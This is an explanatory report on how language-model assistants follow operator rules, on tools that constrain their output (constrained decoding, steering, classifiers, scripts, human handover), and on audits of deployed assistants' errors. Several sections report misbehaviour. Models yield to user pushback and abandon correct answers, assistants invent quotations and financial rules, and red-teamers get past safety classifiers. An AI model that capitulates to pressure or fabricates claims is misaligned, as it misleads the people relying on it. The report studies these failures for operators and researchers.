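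### Exact instructions, and many of them at once

Models can break a rule even when nobody contradicts it. IFBench, a test from the research institute Ai2, measures how precisely models follow instructions about their output. Ai2 (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a three-sentence summary that includes one word and avoids another. Code can check such rules, so no human or model has to judge the output. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the test has 58 kinds of constraint, chosen to differ from those that models commonly train on.

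Testing unfamiliar constraints matters because *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and handled others poorly. A model that scores well on familiar rules, such as a word limit, may therefore do worse with a shop's unusual format for order numbers. IFBench counts sentences exactly, and so more reliably than a human judge, but it can't assess whether they are polite.

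Rules become harder to follow when they depend on one another. *IFHierBench* (2026) tests nested instructions. For example, a shop might tell a model to answer in two parts, list the steps for a return in the second part, and name the relevant page in each step. Performance fell sharply at the first level of nesting. At a depth of three, GPT-5.5 followed every instruction in 35.3% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 22.7%, while no other model exceeded 6.0%.

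Most of the weaker models followed many of the individual instructions but rarely all of them. Gemini 3 Flash instead tended to miss the outer structure, which left the instructions inside it with nothing to apply to. *IFHierBench* suggests that training data consist mostly of flat lists of instructions, so it seems sensible for operators to write their rules as a flat list too.

### Long conversations

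In a long chat, the system prompt may be thousands of tokens away from the customer's latest message. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* notes that many turns can separate a rule from the request that conflicts with it, which makes failures harder to study. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, on which models followed instructions less well as contexts grew longer and instructions more complex. It also traces a popular claim, that compliance collapses between the fifth and the twentieth turn, to an illustrative example in a blog post. McCauley and colleagues' tests don't show whether compliance falls over a long chat, because each test has only one user message.

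The best-known experiment on conversations is *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the same pieces arrived together in one message, so it came mainly from spreading them over several turns. Models often attempted an answer too early, making assumptions about the missing details that they then failed to abandon.

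This tests instructions that arrive gradually, which is how customers usually write. A customer may ask about returning headphones, mention a turn later that they were a gift, and then add that they are faulty. The test does not measure how quickly a model drifts from a system prompt that was complete from the start. To measure that, the shop would have to replay its own long chats and check whether the model followed the rules at each turn.

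### Wording and repeated runs

Small changes to a system prompt can greatly affect how often a model follows a rule. In one set-up, Geng and colleagues added a statement that the model must always follow the rule. On short prompts, this raised GPT-4o's compliance from 47.0% to 63.8% and Llama 70B's from 14.2% to 31.7%. On longer and more realistic prompts, GPT-4o gained only 4.9 points. Repeating the task in the system prompt lowered GPT-4o's compliance on the short prompts to 31.3%.

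McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of the same rules on 99 scenarios. Average compliance rose from 78.3% with the plain version to 93.2% with one that added clauses closing loopholes and telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third version also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, and the average fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B improved from 70.6% to 82.0%. The third version was harder to pass because the model had to keep the original rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so the lower average does not mean that models broke the original rule more often. But the differences between models do show that wording that works on one may do badly on another, so the shop would need to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

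Even an identical prompt can produce different answers. Sampling is the main reason, but answers can still vary on shared servers when the model always chooses the most probable token (greedy decoding). In 2025, Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to Qwen 3 235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and received 80 different answers. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and therefore the text that follows.

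Benchmark totals hide most of this variation. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, the system-prompt scores of the twelve models with detailed results had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 1.9 points over the five runs. Suppose a model passes each of the 499 conflicts independently with a probability of 85%. With equal weights, its total would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, yet two runs would give different verdicts on about a quarter of the conflicts (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). A model's score can therefore be stable even when its answers are very unstable, so an operator should record how often the model passes each test question as well as the total.

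### How small failure rates add up

τ-bench, a 2024 test from the company Sierra, measures consistency directly. A model handles simulated retail and airline customers, and the benchmark runs each task several times. Its measure pass^k is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. With M tasks, n runs of each and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

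The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If a task succeeds in nine runs out of ten, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so its contribution to pass^2 is 80%.

If every run has an independent 90% chance of success, the probability that all eight runs of a task succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. That figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard. At the other extreme, if a model always succeeded on nine tasks out of ten and always failed on the tenth, its single-run success rate and its pass^8 would both be 90%.

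Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs of τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so many of its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Concentrated failures are easier for a shop to find before launch than scattered ones, because the same question fails repeatedly. But if a check detects a scattered failure, a second attempt will often fix it.

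The same arithmetic applies to many rules in one reply. If the shop's system prompt has 25 rules that apply to every reply, and the model follows each one 98% of the time, it follows all of them in about 60% of replies (0.98²⁵). At 5,000 replies a day, about 2,000 would break at least one rule. To follow all 25 rules in 95% of replies, the model would have to follow each one about 99.8% of the time.

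Rules are not independent either. A model that overlooks the whole system prompt breaks many rules in the same reply, so for the same failure rate per rule, more of the other replies are fully correct. Competing rules have the opposite effect. If a reply can have only two sentences but must mention the time limit, the condition of the box, the postage and the order number, keeping one rule makes it harder to keep another. If each of 25 rules is kept in 98% of replies, the share of replies that keep all 25 is between 50% and 98%, however the rules affect each other. The lower limit is 50% because 25 rules that each fail in 2% of replies can spoil at most half of them. This range assumes that the 98% was measured with the other rules present. Testing each rule alone probably gives a rate that is too high.

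### When users push back

A customer who is told he is too late may insist that the limit is 60 days. Models often give way to users who disagree with them, a tendency known as sycophancy. UNESCO and University College London studied it in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Das (2026) writes in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the study covered up to 33 models, nine data sets, 13 languages and 656 questions on climate policy. To test for sycophancy, researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence.

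Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, which implies that the models kept most of their correct answers. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's news story.

Press accounts differ on how many models endorsed false claims. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that every model eventually confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues reports that every model yielded to pressure but that only some could be pushed into endorsing such claims. The second account is safer to rely on, since a model can withdraw a correct answer without adopting the user's false one.

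Mild doubt from the user changes fewer answers than a false assertion does. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. When the user asserted something false, models changed 15% to 34% of their answers. Depending on the model, 13% to 27.5% of initially correct judgements became wrong.

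Whether a model gives way to pressure from a user seems to depend mostly on the question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models on 200 items with reasoning switched off, and tested two of them again with maximum reasoning. It applied 13 kinds of pressure to each item in four-turn conversations and graded 103,939 replies. The strongest factor was how hard it was for the model to verify the user's claim and whether its training had included a safeguard on that subject. Removing this factor from a statistical model of the results lowered its McFadden R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the model family and only 0.009 for the type of pressure.

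Models rarely abandoned the correct answer to a hard problem they could reliably solve. On difficult puzzles, the two models adopted the user's wrong answer 19.2% and 12.5% of the time without reasoning, and never with maximum reasoning. These results are more encouraging than UNESCO's but don't contradict them. The UNESCO figures average over many models and questions, while the puzzles have answers that a model can work out. A model can't derive most facts about the climate by reasoning, so it has fewer ways to confirm them when a user disputes them.

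For the shop, this suggests that an assistant with the policy in its context will probably enforce the return limit, because it can easily check the customer's claim against the policy. It is more likely to make a mistake when the customer says that a clerk promised him an exception last week, because nothing in the context confirms or refutes that. The model needs either a tool to look up the promise or a rule to pass such claims to staff. Otherwise it may take the customer's word, as many models did at the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge*.

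### Whether full obedience is the goal

A good model should not follow every instruction. If a shop told its assistant to deny that customers have any legal right to return faulty goods, the assistant should refuse. The hierarchy allows for this by ranking the model developer's rules above the operator's. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, stricter training on the hierarchy reduced unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy, so the model refused one source more often because it obeyed another better. Customers are also sometimes right. If the search returns the shop's old page and a customer quotes the new policy, a model that never changes its answer will repeat the error.

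This justifies some disobedience, but it accounts for few of the failures above. Most of the tests use rules about length, language, format or banned words, and following these rules harms no customer. It is a better defence for some of the conflicts in *Control Illusion*. When an operator asks for at least ten sentences and the user wants fewer than five, many operators would be happy with the short version. But if the models had deliberately sided with the user, they would probably have mentioned the conflict more often. They mentioned it in between 0.1% (Qwen) and 20.3% (Llama 70B) of responses. Even when Llama 70B mentioned the conflict, it followed the system prompt's rule only 30.7% of the time and the user's 37.7%, and satisfied neither in the rest.

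An operator can resolve many such conflicts in advance by writing the exception into the rule, for example "at most two sentences, unless the customer asks for more detail". If a rule has no exceptions and code can check it, the operator can also add constrained decoding or an output filter. The remaining problem is predictability. If a model always declines to misstate customers' legal rights and explains why, the shop's staff can correct the instruction, but if it drops the two-sentence limit in one reply out of fifty for no stated reason, they don't know what to change.

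## Restricting what a model can output

Instructions only change how probable each token is, even when training has taught the model which instructions take priority. Operators can also use controls that work whether or not the model follows its instructions. Software can forbid certain tokens, adjust the model's probabilities or internal numbers, check a finished draft, or send text that people wrote in advance.

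### Forbidding tokens

At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a formal rule. Suppose a shop's software sends a model the question of whether a customer can return opened headphones after 40 days, and can only process "yes", "no" or "unknown". The model tends to begin with "Sure", so constrained decoding blocks that word and leaves only the three allowed answers.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking "Sure" |
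|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "yes" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "no" | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "unknown" | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The software sets the forbidden probability to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.50. For a token v, a set A of allowed tokens and the model's distribution p, the new distribution is

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathbb{1}[v\in A]}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{u\in A}p(u)$$

The answer now always has the right form, but the most likely one is "yes", which is wrong.

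Restricting a model to a list of three words is easy. For longer patterns, *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) turns the rule into a finite automaton, a set of states and the characters that lead from one to another. In the paper's example, the rule describes decimal numbers and the model has only five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the automaton rules out "A". If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain.

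Testing every token at every step would be slow, because even the small model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf work out in advance which tokens each state allows, so each step needs only a lookup. Nested formats such as JSON, which stores data in named fields, also require a stack to track open brackets.

Their own demonstration shows the method's limits. They asked GPT-2 when Noam Chomsky was born, and it answered that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. When they allowed only years beginning with 19, it answered 1952, which fits the required format but is wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

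Commercial services now offer constrained decoding as a standard feature. The operator supplies a schema listing the fields and the type of value each may hold, and the service compiles it into a grammar that constrains the model's reply. Anthropic launched its version in November 2025, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The company's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, notes that a reply may still not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit, and that capitalization may differ from the schema's. The feature also cannot enforce a maximum value for a number or a maximum length for text. It does not work together with Anthropic's citation feature, so an operator who wants both structured output and citations has to generate them in separate requests.

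A schema can even cause hallucinations. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* cautions that the model always tries to fill in the schema, even when the input is unrelated. If the shop requires a whole number for the return limit and the search finds no policy, the model has to invent a number. The schema should therefore allow "unknown" or an empty value, and the prompt should explain when to use it.

### Whether format limits harm reasoning

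Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format requirements make models worse at tasks that need reasoning. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B got 75.1% right in free text but 48.9% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. Classification often improved, perhaps because a short list of permitted answers leaves less room for error. Some of the damage came from the order of the output. When asked to join the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

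In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts. One told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or the fields it should fill in. With better prompts, the same Llama model did slightly better with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks, including 78% against 77% on the maths problems. Kurt's company, .txt, specialises in structured generation and has a commercial interest in this result, but later academic work supports his main point.

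*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of blocking tokens by using the same prompts with and without blocking. For six models with public weights, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking tokens lowered it by a further 1.6. Blocking raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

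Most of the loss disappeared when the models could reason before they had to follow the format. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Hidden reasoning before a single formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format. However, blocking tokens to enforce XML, another data format, cut GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition maths by 59 points. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", but did not have this problem with JSON. Operators should therefore test the combination of model and format they plan to use.

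*Thinking Before Constraining*, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), combines both stages in one call. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software starts to block tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) suggests why a free draft helps. It measures the distortion at each step as ln(1/Z), where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. In the headphones example, Z is 0.50 and the distortion is 0.69. If the model first writes that the customer bought the headphones 40 days ago and the limit is 30, Z might rise to 0.95, reducing the distortion to 0.05. The draft should also make "no" more likely than "yes". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) likewise concludes that constraining does little harm when the model already favours valid tokens.

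A later paper, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), proves that blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the rule permits that answer. The answer's probability is divided by the product of the Z values at the steps leading to it, none of which exceeds 1. In the example, the probability of "no" rises from 0.15 to 0.30. A wrong answer can also become more likely, and the probability of "yes" doubles too.

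Rules that contain information about the task help most. In tests on joining letters, accuracy rose by up to 17.4% when the rule also specified the number of letters in the answer. Similarly, the shop's code could compare 40 days with the limit and forbid "yes", which would raise the probability of "no" to 0.75. The code would then have made the decision, so the shop may as well use its result directly.

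*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that when a model reasons before answering, the guarantee holds only if it finishes reasoning, since a model that runs out of tokens first leaves an empty answer. Field order can also keep the reasoning from coming first. Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation would come after a required answer, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

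### Distortion from blocking one token at a time

Constrained decoding checks whether each token keeps the output valid so far, but not how likely the model is to finish validly from there. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits, where a string that begins with 0 must contain only zeros. If a model gives every five-digit string the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time, and constrained decoding then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out with a probability of 1/2.

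In the shop, this could lead the model to invent a claim. Suppose "yes" must be followed by an eight-digit return code. The model would supply one unprompted only one time in ten, because nobody has given it a code. With the mask, it still answers "yes" 60% of the time, now with a made-up code.

The proposed correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish validly:

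$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{text, valid})\;\propto\;p(\text{token}\mid\text{text})\;p(\text{valid}\mid\text{text, token})$$

If "no" and "unknown" always finish validly, the three products are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing by their total gives 13% for "yes", 65% for "no" and 22% for "unknown".

Calculating the second factor exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a method by Park and colleagues that estimates it from earlier samples. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor on 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar. On average, the predictor brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than plain blocking did. It took at most 1.25 times as long, while Park's method took up to 20 times as long. They tested logical expressions and database queries, which have much more complicated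 grammars than a typical support reply. The shop can more simply let its own software issue the return code after a "yes".

### Steering by attribute

The same formula works for attributes other than validity, such as politeness or staying on topic. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write it as

$$p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1},a)\;\propto\;p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\;p(a\mid x_{1:i})$$

where x₁ to xᵢ are tokens and a is the attribute. The language model supplies the first factor. A small classifier supplies the second by estimating, from the unfinished text, whether the completed text will have the attribute.

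Suppose the shop wants a polite refusal and the model is choosing the first word.

| First word | Model's probability | Chance of a polite reply | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| "Nope" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Yang and Klein tested the method with a version of GPT-2. Human raters judged 78% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 16% without steering, and found them slightly more fluent. In translation from Spanish, the method raised a formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without reducing translation quality. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations reached 0.97, but the quality score fell by more than half because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

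The method cannot guarantee that the output has the desired attribute, because the classifier makes mistakes and checks only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. It also needs the model's probabilities at every step, so it mainly suits operators who run their own models. It is unclear whether the method would still work better than simply asking a current model to be polite.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

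Activation steering works inside the model. As the model processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the direction associated with a trait, researchers average the activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

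Software then adds the vector v to the activations h while the model runs. The strength α is positive to encourage the trait and negative to suppress it.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues from Anthropic's research programme, automated this procedure. A language model wrote opposing system prompts and test questions from a short description of a trait, and software calculated the vector from the replies. The paper mainly studied malice, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Suppressing a trait in this way worked, but strong steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning made training less likely to build the trait into the weights, and it preserved more of the model's general ability.

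Steering can also affect traits that nobody meant to change. When Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, moderate strengths left general ability almost intact, but steering a feature related to gender bias also changed the model's age bias. Tests of exact wording by Xu, Xu and colleagues showed that steering is also imprecise. For the shop, a vector against hallucination might make the assistant less likely to invent a return limit, but it would not supply the correct one.

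### Checking the finished draft

An output filter is a separate program or model that checks a draft and can block or replace it. A filter can guarantee that replies follow a rule that code can test. Suppose 2% of drafts exceed the shop's limit of two sentences. The software can count the sentences, request another draft if there are too many, and send a fixed message after three failures. If failures are independent, only about 0.0008% of customers get the fixed message, and nobody gets a long reply. Requesting a new draft also avoids the distortion that blocking tokens causes, because it leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable replies unchanged. However, the customer has to wait until a whole draft has passed.

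Restricting topics and tone requires a classifier, which can miss a bad reply or block a harmless one. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in a January 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, which tested filters against dangerous information, mainly about chemical weapons. The filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In a public test the next month, four participants still got past the filters on all eight levels. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a redesigned version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

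Even if a filter rarely blocks harmless conversations, its mistaken blocks can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a shop's filter had the 2025 rates, and 10 of the shop's 5,000 daily conversations would produce a forbidden reply without the filter. The filter would stop about 9 or 10 of these and block 19 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its blocks would be mistakes. A filter for a shop's topics could have very different rates, which the shop would have to measure on its own conversations.

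### Approved answers and scripted dialogue

The shop can remove the risk of invented wording by having staff write every answer and letting the model only choose among them. Constrained decoding fits this well, because the schema can list the answers' code numbers and the model must return one of them. OpenAI's service accepts up to 1,000 such values. The model can still choose the wrong answer, and at 97% accuracy this would happen to 150 of 5,000 customers a day.

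Fixed answers can't include a customer's purchase date, so many systems combine a language model with scripted steps. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (2023), the model matches a customer's message to a known type of request, and the operator can specify what happens next. In a 2024 design from Rasa, which makes chat assistant software, the model translates the conversation into commands that ordinary code carries out.

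For the headphones, the model might extract from the customer's message that he wants to make a return, that the product is headphones, and that he has opened the box. Code then looks up the order, counts the days and fills in a template: "I'm sorry, but you bought these headphones 40 days ago, and our limit is 30 days." The figures are correct as long as the database is correct and the code found the right order. The model can still misunderstand the customer, for instance by missing the "not" in "I have not opened them". The software can reduce this risk by asking the customer to confirm the details before it decides.

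Unlike older rule-based assistants, such a system can cope with unexpected wording, but it still can't handle requests that nobody has scripted.

### Handing over to staff

Those requests need a person. The operator can tell the model when to hand over a conversation, but a rule in code is more reliable. The software could transfer the conversation whenever no script matches, the filter has blocked two drafts, or the customer presses a button that is always visible.

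Handing conversations over to staff takes a lot of their time. If the shop transfers 8% of its 5,000 conversations a day and each transfer takes six minutes, staff need 40 hours a day, the work of five full-time employees. Transferring too few conversations also causes problems. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. In 2025 it began recruiting staff again so that customers could always reach a person. An operator should therefore count both the transfers that staff didn't need to handle and the conversations the assistant should have transferred.

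### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost in usefulness | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The form, except after a refusal or cut-off | Usually small if the model reasons first | Developers, when the format changes |
| Attribute-guided decoding | Nothing | Slower replies, and some change in wording | Specialists who train the classifier |
| Activation steering | Nothing | Lower general ability when steering is strong | Specialists, again for each new model |
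| Filter by code, with a fixed fallback | The rule that the code tests | Delay, and an occasional stock reply | Developers |
| Filter by classifier | Nothing, but the operator can measure its error rates | Some harmless replies blocked | People who label examples and retest |
| Approved answers | The wording of each answer | No help with unplanned questions | Staff who know the policy |
| Scripts with a model for understanding | The wording and the order of steps | Rigid conversations | Policy staff and developers |
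| Handover | A person makes the decision | Waiting time and wages | Trained staff |

It would make sense for most shops to script the decisions that cost money, such as returns and refunds, and let the model write freely on questions such as which headphones suit a small head. But scripts and approved answers go out of date. If a shop extends its return limit from 30 to 45 days, every answer with "30 days" typed into it becomes false, and the software will keep repeating it. Templates should take the number from a single record that staff update when the policy changes.

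## Errors in deployed assistants and who is liable for them

Most publicly used assistants generate free-form answers, so errors that a script or filter might have stopped still reach people. Several organisations have audited these products on everyday questions, and courts have begun to decide who is liable when an answer is false.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271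 journalists assessed them without seeing which assistant had written each one.

The journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorial slant and the separation of fact from opinion. An issue counted as significant if it materially affected the answer on one of these criteria. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked every significant issue. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and 81% had an issue of any size.

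| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the average considerably. The other three assistants together had a significant issue in about 34% of their answers. Gemini's problem was mainly its sources, which were often missing or did not support its claims. The four assistants were nearly equal in accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers. The share of false answers was therefore lower than the 45% that had a significant issue of any kind.

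Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing an article from 2006. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity supplied quotations from the union and the city council that were not in the articles it cited.

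Error rates varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they compete with assistants for readers and want regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevents the broadcasters from favouring one of the four, but not from judging all of them too harshly. The prompts also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. But broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which should have made the task easier.

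The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of progress. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. This drop is too large to be due to chance, but the tests differed. The first used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which probably hid some of the improvement. The second also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this would have exaggerated the improvement. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size.

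The EBU wrote in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which are for assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have long since overtaken these.

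More recent tests by other organisations are somewhat more encouraging. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked these falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on stories from six BBC regional services, found a performance gap in Hindi. Nine of the ten websites that the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the six services publishes in English.

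### Answers that change from day to day

Asking a model each question only once cannot show whether an error is constant or occasional. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers against reference answers they had written, judging factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

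Full Fact found that many answers were accurate, and that no model repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old figures or policies as current. Others gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a handful of cases models were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these the model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

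A chatbot's answer to the same question might change overnight because of sampling, because the search returns different pages, or because the company has updated the model or its system prompt without telling anyone. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in ten, a single test would have a 90% chance of missing the problem, whereas daily tests over seventy days would reveal about seven errors.

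Full Fact's findings depended on which questions it asked. In August 2026 its staff asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published its own corrections. A newly invented story is harder than an established question about voter identification, because a search can find few reliable pages about it.

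### Financial answers

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) reported that AI models made mistakes in 57% of their answers about personal finance. Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it benefits if people distrust free chatbots. It put each of 121 questions on topics such as pensions, tax, mortgages and student loans to 18 models five times, which produced more than 10,000 answers. The 57% figure excludes one model that its developer had since retired.

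Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gives the detailed results.

| Models or questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |
| Easiest questions, all models | 46% |
| Hard questions, all models | 88% |

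Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under this strict standard, a model that gets each of six required items right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the time (0.87⁶). The average pass rate in the study was also 43%.

Omissions accounted for more than half of the failures. General incompleteness made up 37.1%, and a missing figure, limit or deadline another 18.4%. If each failed answer counts once, about 32% of all answers failed because they left something out and about 25% failed for other reasons. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3%, or just over 1% of all answers.

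An omission can still be costly, for example if a pension saver never learns of a deadline, but the invented rules are worse. According to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, one model told a borrower that he could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension rule, which could have left a saver with a £17,500 tax charge. Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell said that some advisers had already heard from clients asking whether following odd AI advice had harmed them.

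### Why the error rates are not comparable

These audits don't show that assistants are worse at finance (57% error rate) than at news (45%), because each audit defined an error differently. In the EBU's data, for example, the same 2,709 answers have an error rate of 20% if only significant inaccuracies count, 45% if any significant issue counts, and 81% if minor issues count too.

Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days", and links to the page on delivery charges. The statement is true, so it would pass a test of factual accuracy. The EBU's journalists would probably record the link as a significant sourcing issue. The answer would also fail Saturn's standard if the list of required items included the order number. Full Fact would want to know whether the assistant gave the same answer the next day.

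The audits also differ in what they tested. The EBU tested free products with web search, using questions that many people had asked. Saturn included paid models and added difficult cases in which several tax rules interact. Saturn's models had a higher failure rate even though they were more than a year newer than the EBU's.

Laboratory benchmarks are even further removed from deployed use. AA-Omniscience, for example, does not allow web search. The tests also use different units, since the citation audits count statements or citations, while the EBU and Saturn count whole answers. Journalists grade some tests, and a language model grades others.

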